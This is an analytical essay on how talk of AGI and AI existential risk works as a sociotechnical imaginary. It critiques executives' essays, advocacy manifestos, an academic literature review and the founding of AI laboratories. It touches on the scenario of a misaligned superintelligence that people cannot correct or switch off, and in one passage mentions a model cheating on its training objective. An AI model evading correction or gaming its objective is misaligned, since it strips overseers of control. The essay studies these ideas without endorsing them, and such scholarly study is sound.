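# Sociotechnical imaginaries of AI existential risk, and how talk of AGI shapes the future it describes

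## What a sociotechnical imaginary is, and why AI risk is studied as one

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar examples, and some philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades that artificial intelligence (AI) is another. Their argument usually involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Such an AI might help design better ones, eventually leading to a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. If its goals differ from people's, they may be unable to correct it or switch it off. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, trace this line of thought from I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the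 1960s, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Until 2023, AI existential risk was discussed mostly within a small network of research institutes, online forums and donors. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. These companies are frontier laboratories, meaning they train the most capable AI models, so some signatories were building the technology they warned about. In November the British government hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and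 the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of such models.

Science and technology studies (STS) is the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology and how both gain authority. Its scholars mostly ask what happens to budgets, laws and company charters once enough people treat such a future as coming, rather than whether the signatories were right. They usually take no position on whether the risk is real, a practice called bracketing that has its own critics. The concept they use most often is the sociotechnical imaginary.

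### The definition and its parts

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in *Containing the Atom* (2009). They defined it as a form of social life and order that people imagine together and that is reflected in how a nation designs and carries out its scientific and technological projects. An imaginary presents a future as attainable and as one the state ought to attain. In *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015), Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She added that these visions rest on a shared understanding of the social order that advances in science and technology can bring about and that will in turn support those advances.

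The second definition, from 2015, no longer mentions the nation. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, counts this as one of two main advances of 2015, because companies, social movements and professional societies could now hold imaginaries too. The 2009 paper was about states, and its definition would have to be stretched to cover OpenAI. Scholars still confuse the two definitions. For example, *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of essays by two AI executives, credits the 2015 definition to the 2009 paper.

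A sociotechnical imaginary must be "collectively held", which rules out one person's dream. Richter (2026), in *Negotiating the future of AI*, traces the idea partly to Benedict Anderson's account of nations as imagined communities, whose members feel they belong together even though most of them never meet. This condition is demanding, since a manifesto is good evidence of what its author imagines but only weak evidence that anyone else imagines the same.

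Institutional backing most clearly separates an imaginary from a popular story. From the start, Jasanoff and Kim tied the concept to how a government exercises power through the projects it picks, the money it allocates and the things it builds. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from Jasanoff's Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, describes a loop in which imagined futures help to justify new spending on science and technology, and the advances that follow let the state present itself as a responsible steward of the public good. The vision is therefore both a goal of policy and a way to make policy look legitimate.

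"Publicly performed" covers speeches, hearings, policy papers and demonstrations. Brause, Schäfer and colleagues (2025), in *Sociotechnical imaginaries and public communication*, stress that performance includes concrete actions that can satisfy existing supporters and win new ones. The Bletchley Park summit is an obvious candidate, because governments there presented, on camera, a world in which frontier AI is a danger for states to manage together.

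The remaining term, "desirable", is awkward to apply to extinction. The case from which Jasanoff and Kim built the concept helps with this problem.

### One technology, two national visions

South Korea got nuclear power largely from the United States. President Eisenhower offered peaceful nuclear technology to the world in 1953, the two governments signed a cooperation agreement in 1956, and the American firm Westinghouse supplied South Korea's first commercial reactor, which entered service in 1978. Although the physics and much of the hardware were the same, Jasanoff and Kim argue in *Containing the Atom* that the two states imagined nuclear power quite differently.

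American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of nuclear power, a technology that could escape its makers' control. The central task was containment, through steel and concrete around reactors and licensing procedures for the industry. In South Korea the dominant vision was "atoms for development", in which reactors would help build a modern and self-reliant nation. The state set out to absorb the imported technology and make it Korean.

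On their account, these visions shaped how each country responded to the same shocks. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and moved regulation to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, safety dominated the American debate over nuclear power, and utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades. South Korea kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and after Chernobyl in 1986, developed its own standard design, and in 2009 won a contract to build reactors in the United Arab Emirates. Some Koreans resisted, including residents of Buan, who fought a planned waste site in 2003 until the government gave it up. But accidents abroad did not unsettle South Korea's national project as Three Mile Island had unsettled the American one.

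Factors other than imaginaries could explain a good part of the divergence between South Korea and the United States. South Korea had a state-owned utility and almost no domestic oil or gas, while American utilities faced high interest rates, slowing demand and building costs that had begun to climb before 1979. *Methodological Pointers*, from Jasanoff's group, the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, concedes that interpretive comparison does not necessarily try to establish causal connections that hold across cases. The method instead brings out what people in each place took for granted. This limit matters for AI because many claims about the power of AGI talk are causal, and a close reading of texts cannot establish them on its own.

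### Can a catastrophe be an imaginary?

Nobody in the AI debate desires extinction. Taken literally, then, the 2015 definition seems to leave existential risk out.

Jasanoff's own writing covers feared futures as well as desirable ones. The 2009 paper describes science policies as balancing visions of desirable futures against the fear of failing to reach them and the fear of doing unintended harm on the way. *Sociotechnical imaginaries of low-carbon waste-energy futures*, an article on British waste policy, reproduces the passage. The 2015 book includes negative imaginings along with positive ones, and *Expert views about missing AI narratives* applies this idea to AI. The Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard gives Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and *Godzilla* as examples of fiction that brought feared futures into widely shared imaginaries. *Frankenstein* became the emblem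 of technology out of control, and *Godzilla* helped to define how people after the war pictured nuclear and biological catastrophe.

The American half of the nuclear comparison may be the best answer. That vision centred on a runaway technology from the beginning, and it was desirable because it promised that a competent state would contain the danger. Much of the talk about AI risk follows the same pattern. Oldenburg and Papyshev read a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of extinction, and find survival presented as the condition for any better future. They also read the manifesto of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, and find that he also dreads a future, one of stagnation and overregulation. Each camp holds one of the fears in the 2009 passage, Andreessen that the desired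 future won't be reached and the Institute that pursuing it will do harm.

Others have changed the definition. Brause and colleagues write of "(un)desirable" futures and of paths toward achieving or preventing them, and Richter, Katzenbach and Schäfer likewise allow for powerful actors who spend resources to prevent a future. Hughes (2024) documents such a case in *Hearts and minds*, which follows farmers, teachers, builders and shopkeepers in the west of Ireland who organised against fracking when the government and the oil and gas companies expected it to play an important part in the country's energy supply. The Irish parliament banned fracking in 2017. The campaign was about stopping a future, yet the campaigner Hughes quotes at the outset talks mostly about Leitrim as it already was and could remain, a county of farmers, fishermen, artists and parents.

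Feared and desired futures usually appear together, so AI catastrophe can sensibly be read as part of an imaginary that also includes a world in which somebody averts it. A scholar who describes only the catastrophe misses that second part, which is the political one because it includes an answer to who does the averting. Dropping "desirable" from the definition of an imaginary altogether seems a mistake, because if every widespread dread counts as one, the term means no more than "fear".

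### Forecasts, hype, expectations and vanguard visions

Several neighbouring words often stand in for "imaginary", and the differences decide what counts as evidence.

A forecast assigns a date or a probability to an event and can later be proved wrong. The forecaster may not care how things turn out. "AGI is as likely as not by 2040" is only a forecast until a ministry plans its spending around it and officials start to speak of being ready in time.

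An imaginary can be accurate, whereas hype exaggerates by definition. In South Korea, "atoms for development" was an imaginary even though reactors did come to supply a large share of the country's electricity. Critics who conclude that a vision is overblown because it is an imaginary still need an argument about what the technology can do.

The term "expectation" comes from a neighbouring field, the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about a technology's future attract money, people and obligations in the present. Mads Borup and colleagues defined expectations in 2006 as "real-time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". They are narrower than imaginaries and closer to a particular project. Hendriks and colleagues illustrate the difference with research by Uli Meyer on "Industry 4.0", the German programme for digitally connected factories. Trade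 associations told their members that the technology would make their processes more efficient or open a new line of business, and these expectations helped firms justify particular investments. The imaginary was the broader vision of Germany remaining an industrial power, which a firm could share even if it doubted that its own sensors would pay for themselves.

A vanguard vision is a future that a small group close to a technology puts forward before others widely share it. Hendriks and colleagues credit the term to Stephen Hilgartner. Some vanguard visions become imaginaries. Jasanoff describes four phases in the life of an imaginary: origin, embedding in institutions and culture, resistance, and extension to new places. Hendriks and colleagues warn that a vision does not become an imaginary automatically or linearly. They cite a Swedish case, studied by Christiansen and Carton (2021),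 involving negative emissions technologies, which remove carbon dioxide from the air. Engineers and some policymakers strongly supported these technologies, but the vision resonated little with the wider society.

AI existential risk before 2023 looks like a typical vanguard vision. Its status since then is less clear than the literature tends to assume. Summits and declarations give it some institutional backing, but surveys and interviews are needed to find out how many people outside the field hold the vision, and how firmly. Oldenburg and Papyshev call existential risk one of three dominant imaginaries of AI risk, alongside accelerationism and the critical scholarship that stresses present harms. They examine each through one text, which can show what a vision contains but not how far it has spread.

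Imaginaries are easy to confuse with narratives because scholars so often encounter them as text. But two countries can tell the same story and imagine different things. Richter reports that Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the national AI strategies of the United States, China, France and Germany and found remarkably similar narratives but strikingly different imaginaries.

### Predictions that change what they predict

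All these concepts rest on performativity, the power of a statement to help bring about what it describes, or to prevent it.

The standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who in 1948 described a sound bank ruined by a rumour. Depositors hear that the bank is about to fail, and each reasonably hurries to withdraw their money before the others do. Because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash, the withdrawals make this one fail by the evening, and the initially false rumour comes true.

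A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases and later agreed to end it, and the severe ozone loss that models had projected for the middle of this century is no longer expected. The chemists' claim was about what would happen if emissions continued, and it still holds. But someone who remembers only the warning and knows the ozone layer is still there could easily conclude that the chemists were wrong.

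Both sides of the AI debate face the same problem, because the outcome alone cannot show what effect a prediction had. If no catastrophe comes, the warnings may have been unfounded or they may have worked. If a race to build AGI does come, the people who predicted it may have foreseen it or helped to start it. To tell which, one has to trace who heard the prediction, what they did because of it, and what they would have done otherwise, as Merton could with his depositors.

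Claims of performativity vary in strength. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, writing about the formulas that options traders use, distinguished four grades. In the first, people use a formula, and in the second, their use of it makes some difference to the market. In the third, it makes the market match the formula more closely, and in the fourth, less closely. Only the last two correspond to the bank and the ozone layer. When a scholar writes that AGI talk "performs" the future, the evidence often shows only that people in positions of power talk this way, which is the weakest grade. A warning can also bring about something that its author neither predicted nor wanted, which is neither self-fulfilling nor self-defeating.

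### Three arguments that critics run together

A common complaint is that talk of AI doom is hype from companies, that it helps them build AI, and that it distracts people from the harm the companies are already doing. These three claims would need different evidence, and any one of them could be true while the other two are false.

According to the legitimation argument, catastrophe narratives justify the development they warn against, whatever the speakers intend. The reasoning is that if the technology is coming anyway and is deadly in careless hands, careful people should build it first. A founder who sincerely fears the technology makes this case more effectively than a cynic. Supporting the argument would require records from the time of the decision, such as founding documents, letters and investor pitches, in which people give the danger as a reason to build. It would also require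 some reason to think that the money or the researchers would have gone elsewhere without this reasoning. Later interviews are weaker evidence because many people describe a decision in noble terms after making it for other reasons. Cases in which the same warning led people to stop would count against the argument, at least in its general form.

The marketing argument holds that companies warn of catastrophe deliberately, to make their products look powerful. Because this is a claim about intent, it fails if the warnings are sincere. Analysing a text's effects cannot establish it, since an honest warning might also help sell the product. Supporting evidence could come from internal messages, differences between what executives say in public and in private, or warnings that cluster around product launches and funding rounds. Evidence against it would include people who gave the same warning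 before they had anything to sell, and warnings that lost a company customers or led to regulation it had opposed.

The distraction argument holds that attention to extinction takes attention or resources from present harms, such as biased systems, surveillance and poor working conditions. Oldenburg and Papyshev report a version of it in which predictions of doom shift the focus of governance toward speculative risks and away from present-day interventions. The argument does not depend on corporate motives, since academic philosophers could also draw attention away from present harms. Supporting it requires data on both subjects over time, such as newspaper coverage, grants, parliamentary hours or staff, and a reason to think that one grew at the other's expense. A falling share of coverage is not enough, because coverage of bias could double and still fall as a share of the total if coverage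 of extinction grew enough. The main difficulty is establishing what would have happened otherwise. A minister who spent an afternoon on superintelligence might have spent it on biased software or on something unrelated to AI, such as fisheries.

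## How texts make one AI future look settled

Foreclosure is the narrowing of choice that happens when people treat one future as the only possible one. Governments can foreclose a future physically, for example by building one kind of power station instead of another. Writers can only leave out other futures or make them sound undesirable, and they depend on readers to accept the account. Scholars have looked for this kind of writing in essays by two chief executives, manifestos from three opposed camps, and academic papers on existential risk. In each, they found authors presenting a contested future as more or less given, but none of the scholars measured whether readers were convinced.

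### Two executives describe the next age

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, posted "The Intelligence Age", an essay of about a thousand words, on his website on 23 September 2024. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", which runs to about ten thousand words, that October. Barkett compares the two using critical discourse analysis, asking what each passage assumes, what it leaves out and what authority it gives its author. He finds the same four rhetorical operations in both.

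Barkett calls the first operation self-exemption, which means disowning the role of prophet and then taking it. Amodei opens with four reasons why he and Anthropic have said little about AI's benefits, including that he doesn't want to come across as a propagandist and dislikes hearing company leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He then forecasts the defeat of most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and the lasting triumph of liberal democracy. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the prophecy more credible, because it seems to come from someone who has seen through prophets, though he does not accuse Amodei of bad faith. His example from Altman is weaker. Altman grants that the new age "will not be an entirely positive story" before turning to the size of the upside, but he is conceding a risk there, not disowning the role of prophet. The sentence belongs under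 the third operation, so only Amodei's essay offers good evidence of the first.

Teleological naturalization means telling history as movement toward a goal, so that AGI looks like the next natural stage. Altman writes that technology took people from the Stone Age to the Agricultural Age and then to the Industrial Age, and that the path to the Intelligence Age is "paved with compute, energy, and human will". Barkett points out that calling it a path implies the destination is already set. Amodei gives a moral version, writing that humanity was already heading toward democracy and Enlightenment values and that AI is a chance to get there sooner.

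Barkett relies most on three words of Altman's, "deep learning worked", which he reads as turning years of disputed bets and heavy spending into a brute fact. But Altman mentions the spending in the rest of the sentence, which Lockwood quotes in notes also titled *The Intelligence Age*. It says that deep learning improved predictably with scale "and we dedicated increasing resources to it". A different line supports Barkett better. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon*, Altman also wrote that "humanity discovered an algorithm" able to learn any distribution of data. This credits humanity with the work of a fairly small number of researchers, many of them on company salaries.

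In qualified acknowledgment, the author admits a problem but immediately dismisses it, leaving the forecast unchanged. Altman accepts that AI will change jobs, then writes that he has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". He adds that nobody now misses the lamplighter's job and that a lamplighter would find today's prosperity unimaginable. Barkett describes Altman's concession to risk in general as a single sentence, but this is an undercount. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports that Altman also warned of wars over AI, and of AI becoming a tool for rich people, if computing power stays scarce. This admission is graver than any Barkett quotes from him, but it still fits Barkett's argument because the remedy is more computing power, which OpenAI already wanted.

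The fourth operation is implicit indispensability, in which the author hardly mentions his company but describes a future that nobody can reach without companies like it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors, and Barkett argues that in both, "we" shifts between humanity and the company. In Altman's "we dedicated increasing resources", for example, "we" could mean humanity or OpenAI. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, but there are at least three, two of them in the opening paragraphs. He also puts "quasi-religious" in quotation marks where Amodei wrote "essentially religious terms". These errors don't damage the argument much, but they matter because it relies on a close reading of individual words.

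One could reply that Amodei was hedging. Barkett proposes that a real hedge narrows the claims that come after it or lets in alternatives, and he is right that Amodei's opening list does neither. Elsewhere, though, Amodei presents the whole essay as a sketch of the world "if everything goes right", and he names five limits on what intelligence can achieve, among them missing data and the fixed speed of processes in cells and animals. These limits do narrow his claims, because they lead him to reject the idea that a superintelligence would transform the world in seconds or days.

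Barkett argues that the limits Amodei describes make his optimistic numbers feel calculated, and he has a point about the numbers. Amodei guesses at a tenfold speed-up in biology, then says he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, without a model for choosing between the two. But Barkett treats Altman's brevity about doubt as the confidence of a prophet and Amodei's length as a simulation of scientific rigour. He faults both approaches, so it is hard to see what an executive could write about doubt that he would judge differently.

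### Why two rivals sound alike

The four operations matter to Barkett mainly because he finds them in both essays. OpenAI and Anthropic compete, their leaders have different public personalities, and the companies profess different attitudes to risk, so each has a reason to sound unlike the other. Barkett argues that if the essays merely expressed a personality or a communications strategy, their structure would differ more than it does. He concludes that the two firms' position shapes what their leaders write. Both work on technology that few outsiders understand, with little settled regulation, enormous sums at stake and a public that suspects their motives. A company in that position has to justify its authority, and a story in which AGI is coming anyway and needs good stewards provides that justification.

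He qualifies this by saying that imitation, coordination and shared market pressure may each explain part of the resemblance, and that rivals in an uncertain new field can all gain by telling the same story. He also limits the claim to firms that put safety first, address policymakers, work at the technical frontier and speak of civilizational stakes, and he thinks no third firm does all four. He says the lack of a comparison narrows his claim and makes it easier to defend, but it also leaves nothing to test the claim against.

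His choice of essays is a bigger problem. He wanted two documents of the same genre, a chief executive's essay for the general public, so that differences of genre would not affect the comparison. But the genre may explain much of what he finds. Amodei says he will describe the upside, and any two essays on how well things could go will be optimistic and treat risks as obstacles on the way. Those similarities are therefore weak evidence about the two executives' institutional position.

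The design also cannot rule out imitation. Barkett counts it as a strength that the essays appeared within weeks of each other, but those weeks gave Amodei time to read Altman's. The two men also knew each other from OpenAI, where Amodei led research before he left to co-found Anthropic. Market pressure is another possible explanation. In *An AI Call to Arms*, written at the time, Siegler suggested that one reason for the timing of Altman's essay might be a funding round of more than $6 billion. Any company raising that much money has reason to make the future look large and close. Barkett replies that treating the essays as signals to investors takes a company's interests as given, whereas the essays help to create the role of humanity's steward and then express that role's interests. That may be true, but we would expect the same essays under either account.

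The story is also older than both companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev trace it to 1961, when the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. The writers Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 claimed that AI was bound to surpass human intelligence. Altman and Amodei may have taken their sense of destiny from books that many people in their field had read.

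Altman's and Amodei's next essays partly test Barkett's claim of four shared operations. Altman kept to the optimistic form. In the extracts from his June 2025 essay in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025), he writes that humanity is close to building superintelligence and that the future "can be vastly better than the present". Zvi's blog post *On The Adolescence of Technology* describes Amodei's follow-up essay of that name as being about the dangers, and about the need to minimize them while keeping the benefits. Amodei still held the same job at the same company, so the position does not dictate the optimistic form. Barkett could answer that an essay about danger may make its author's company look just as indispensable. That is probably true, but Barkett would then be claiming only one shared operation instead of four.

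Barkett suggests that future work add Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but two other comparisons would be more informative. The first is with people who share the outlook but don't run a laboratory. If they write this way too, the firms' position isn't needed to explain it. The second is with the same executives' letters to investors or testimony to legislators, where the operations should still appear if position produces them but be less common if genre does.

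### What an absent alternative shows

Barkett argues that the essays close off other futures by omitting them. Futures in which AGI arrives more slowly, under different institutions, or for the benefit of different people "simply do not appear", even as positions to argue against. A reader who has accepted that history progresses from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age will think of such futures as old-fashioned.

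Omissions are hard to use as evidence, because a thousand-word essay leaves out nearly everything. They are more informative when the missing option was under serious discussion at the time of writing. Slower development was one such option when Altman published his essay in 2024, eighteen months after an open letter asked for a six-month pause. He chose to write about the path to superintelligence without mentioning that some people wanted to stop.

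Amodei's essay is less sweeping because it treats the development of AI as settled but the risks as open. In the first item of his opening list, Amodei writes that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", unless the risks derail everything, and that "powerful market forces" drive it. He writes that the risks "are not predetermined" and that people can do a great deal about them. Barkett quotes only the label of this item, although it states inevitability more plainly than the passages he does quote. A reader who accepts it can still argue about safety measures but has no reason to discuss whether to build AI. Unlike a procession of Ages, the claim about market forces is something an economist could examine. The view in the essay also did not stop Amodei from arguing for a slower pace in 2026.

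Barkett also asks who is left out of writing these visions of the future. Both essays present poor countries as places that AI will help, and Amodei imagines growth raising income per head in sub-Saharan Africa to China's present level within a decade. The objection, which holds even if the forecast comes true, is that the people concerned have no part in deciding what the technology is for or which risks are acceptable.

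Barkett acknowledges that he has no evidence of whether this rhetoric works on readers. He calls the essays attempts to project an imaginary and leaves their success to later research. Technology writers who published reactions did not simply accept Altman's claims. Siegler called his promises "grandiose (and vague)". Lockwood quoted the line about superintelligence in "a few thousand days" and added that it was "a bit lofty". The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* noted his admission that it might take longer. These few reactions are a poor guide to what investors or ministers thought of the essay, but they show that its rhetoric does not automatically persuade readers.

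### Three camps, each with its own "unless"

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that people with very different aims write about AI much as a company selling it might be expected to, as though it were inevitable. They examined the two texts already mentioned, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's "The Problem" (2025) and Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), along with the "Research Philosophy" (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups. Each is a manifesto-like text from a prominent member of its camp. An individual represents accelerationism because it has few formal organisations. They compared the future society each text describes, the groups and values it favours, the role it gives to science, and whether it leaves room for people to change course.

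| | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Survival first, because a misaligned superintelligence would wipe out humanity | Abundance from ever faster growth | Technology that repairs injustice and serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Safety; if AI goes wrong, everyone loses | Markets and ambition; builders lead and regulators obstruct | Care and shared authorship; communities take part and receive pay for it |
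| Role of science and technology | Capable of great progress, but AI may take it out of human hands | The answer to every material problem | Political, and sometimes best left unbuilt |
| Who can change course | Governments, acting together and soon | Entrepreneurs, if others leave them alone | Communities organising from below |

Many critical scholars would object to the last column, because they see themselves as documenting harm that is already happening, and "imaginary" sounds like a word for other people's fantasies. Oldenburg and Papyshev include them because DAIR's text also contains a desirable future, expressed as a wish to "dare to imagine better futures", and a view of who should hold power and what technology is for. That fits the definition of an imaginary as well as Andreessen's vision of growth does. Including them seems right, since a scholar who applies the word only to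 opponents judges them without argument. The label also doesn't make the harms less real, because a biased hiring system turns away actual applicants whatever future its critics hope for.

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main finding is that all three texts are deterministic. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects catastrophe, Andreessen expects prosperity if markets are free, and DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality. This finding needs qualifying, because each forecast contains an "unless" or an "if". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, campaigns for an international agreement to halt superintelligence, so it cannot believe that superintelligence is inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev also asked how the three groups construct AI's future as inevitable, not whether they do, so their question partly assumed the finding.

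Each camp allows for more than one future, but for only one way of reaching the good one, which is its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a global off switch, Andreessen free markets and DAIR grassroots power. These texts close off the choice of remedy. A city that would rather try product liability or a stronger labour inspectorate will find little in any of them that helps.

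One text per camp shows what a prominent member publicly endorses and makes contrasts easy to see. For example, only DAIR's text treats refusing to build something as an achievement. But one text cannot show how typical that member is, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot. In their background section, for instance, they report that some critical scholarship treats AI's harms as so deeply embedded that governing them is futile, yet DAIR asks for paid participation and community control of research, which would be pointless if reform were futile. The texts also differ in kind. DAIR's is largely a guide to doing research decently, so it may leave out superintelligence only because the subject did not come up.

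The table's biggest omission is a fourth column for the frontier laboratories. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants to stop AI development and Andreessen wants to speed it up. The laboratories fit neither description because they both warn about AI and build it, and their view has the most money behind it. Oldenburg and Papyshev also point out deterministic assumptions in several governments' AI policies, but they say they do not know how such ideas get from manifestos into government policy.

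### Undefined AGI and exact percentages

For a broad review of academic writing on AI existential risk, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of scholarly publications, Scopus and Web of Science, on 27 September 2024. They looked for papers linking AI with phrases such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 233 papers, or 188 without duplicates, and used the abstracts to choose 110 to read in full. At least two of the three researchers read each one, using a shared coding sheet. They dropped another 29 that didn't meet their criteria, which left 81.

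The list of papers is public, so readers who doubt the findings can check them. Not every critique in the genre can be checked this way. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), an overview that covers science fiction, religion and the effective altruism movement, also criticizes AGI as a vague notion that opens the way to unfounded claims. But Grba chose his own examples, and an author who does that can find vagueness in any field.

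In the 81 papers, Bareis and colleagues found authors who start by discussing AI and switch to AGI at about the point where consciousness or sentience comes up. Few define AGI. One paper divides the future into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious, while noting that people disagree about whether this is possible. Bareis and colleagues conclude that AGI, as these authors use it, is closer to a mindset than to a theory. Without a definition, nobody could say what would count as AGI failing to arrive, so authors can always describe it as still to come.

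Not every paper has this problem. The philosopher Leonard Dung, for instance, describes dangerous systems as ones that beat people at strategically important tasks such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Bareis and colleagues object to this too, because they think it borrows an engineer's picture of the mind and applies it to people. They may be right, but one can test whether a system persuades or hacks better than people, and the argument for danger does not need the system to be conscious. Treating both kinds of definition as having the same fault hides the fact that only one kind leads to claims that evidence could count against.

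The reviewers were struck by how many authors put numbers on the future. Several papers cite a survey, published in 2018, in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another paper, according to Bareis and colleagues, suggests that systems built on language models could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues call such figures "technologies of distance", a phrase they take from the historian Theodore Porter. A number looks impartial and makes its author look like an expert. If a measure would cut the danger by a given percentage, it seems irresponsible not to take it.

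Some of this precision is certainly spurious, since there is no record of past AGI catastrophes from which anyone could derive 0.05%. But "50% by 2061" is more open to correction than a claim that the Intelligence Age lies ahead, and other people can ask how the figure was reached. Bareis and colleagues write that the numbers have an important psychological effect, but this goes beyond their evidence, since they read papers and tested no readers. One could easily test the claim by showing people the same warning with and without a percentage and seeing which they believe.

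Bareis and colleagues' third finding is that almost none of the papers discuss what an AI needs before it can run out of control: funding, chips, data, server farms and a government that permits them. The papers generally present AI as growing more capable by itself. The corpus does contain dissenting papers, which Bareis and colleagues treat as stark exceptions. David Thorstad, a philosopher, argues that talk of an intelligence explosion ignores physical limits on shrinking transistors and the falling productivity of research. Dominic Leggett compares runaway AI to the corporation, a machine that people have already built to pursue a single goal, the return on capital.

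### What the journals leave out

The finding about material conditions holds for the 81 papers but not for the wider argument about AGI, which includes texts the search could not have found. The executives' essays mention many material conditions. Altman writes that compute and energy pave the path and, as heise online reports, that AI will need a great many chips. Amodei bases one of his assumptions on the expected size of computing clusters in about 2027. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI, which circulated outside the journals as a draft report, starts from how much computation training would need and what that would cost.

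Bareis and colleagues included only indexed publications because they expected peer review to select for well-argued work. Yet they cite an earlier survey observing that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. Researchers on AI risk often publish first as preprints, or on forums where colleagues criticise a post within hours, and laboratories publish tests of their own models as company reports. The search terms narrow the sample further, since a paper showing that a model learned to cheat on its training objective would turn up only if it mentioned extinction, catastrophe or rogue AI. The sample therefore leans toward academics who write about existential risk and includes fewer researchers who run experiments.

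The exclusion affects both sides, since Bareis and colleagues say that critical voices also seem to publish elsewhere. They concede that the two databases do not cover every scientific view in the field. The full literature might therefore contain better arguments for the risk, better arguments against it, or more bad arguments than the journals publish, and we cannot tell which from the 81 papers. Bareis and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they call AI existential risk a speculative "wishful worry" rather than a plausible future that policymakers should prioritise. Weak papers are a reason to distrust those papers, but the plausibility of the risk depends on the best case anyone has made for it, wherever it was published. Applying the same coding sheet to forum posts, preprints and laboratory reports would be a much harder test of the claim that people who fear AGI overlook chips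 and money.

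## How a warning becomes a reason to found a laboratory

The legitimation argument is easiest to test on the founding of companies. A founder has to tell donors and recruits why the world needs another laboratory, and a lawsuit has made some of those explanations public. Written out, the reasoning that critics attribute to the founders goes like this:

1. Somebody will build AGI whether or not we do.
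2. AGI could cause a catastrophe if careless people build it.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise get there first.
4. So we should build it first.

The argument for founding a laboratory rests on three factual claims, that AGI is coming anyway, that it is dangerous, and that the founders would build it more carefully than others. These claims come from different people. Forecasters and company executives say that AGI is coming anyway. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, uses the
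phrase "veneer of inevitability" for the idea that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will. The claim about danger came at first mostly from people without a laboratory, above all Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The founders themselves claim that they will be more careful, and outsiders have little evidence to check this against until the laboratory has been running for some years.

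A warning is therefore only part of the argument for founding a laboratory. Someone who thinks AGI is deadly but people can still stop it has a reason to campaign against laboratories, and Yudkowsky has called for shutting down the large computer clusters that train AI. The danger becomes a reason to found a laboratory only for someone who also believes that nobody can stop AGI and that they would handle it better than their competitors.

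Katja Grace, a researcher who worries about AI risk, questioned the claim that AGI is inevitable in a December 2022 essay, "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI". She argued that people who shared her worry had mostly dismissed slowing AI down without seriously trying it, although societies have held back other technologies, such as human cloning. None of her examples had nearly as much investment behind it as AI has now, so they show that restraint is possible but are weak evidence of how likely it is for AI. But she was right to treat inevitability as something people can affect. Each founder who acts on the belief that nobody can stop AGI adds a laboratory whose staff and investors would lose by stopping, which makes AGI a little harder to stop.

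### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

The philosopher Émile Torres gives the critics' version of the history in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024). In 2006, Yudkowsky, Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel set up the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the promise and danger of AGI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke there in 2010. According to Torres, Hassabis then followed Thiel back to his mansion and asked for money, and Thiel offered $1.85 million. Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind that year with the explicit goal of creating AGI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has called AGI "by far the biggest risk" of the century, also funded it in 2011. Legg wrote the same year, on Yudkowsky's forum LessWrong, that AGI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

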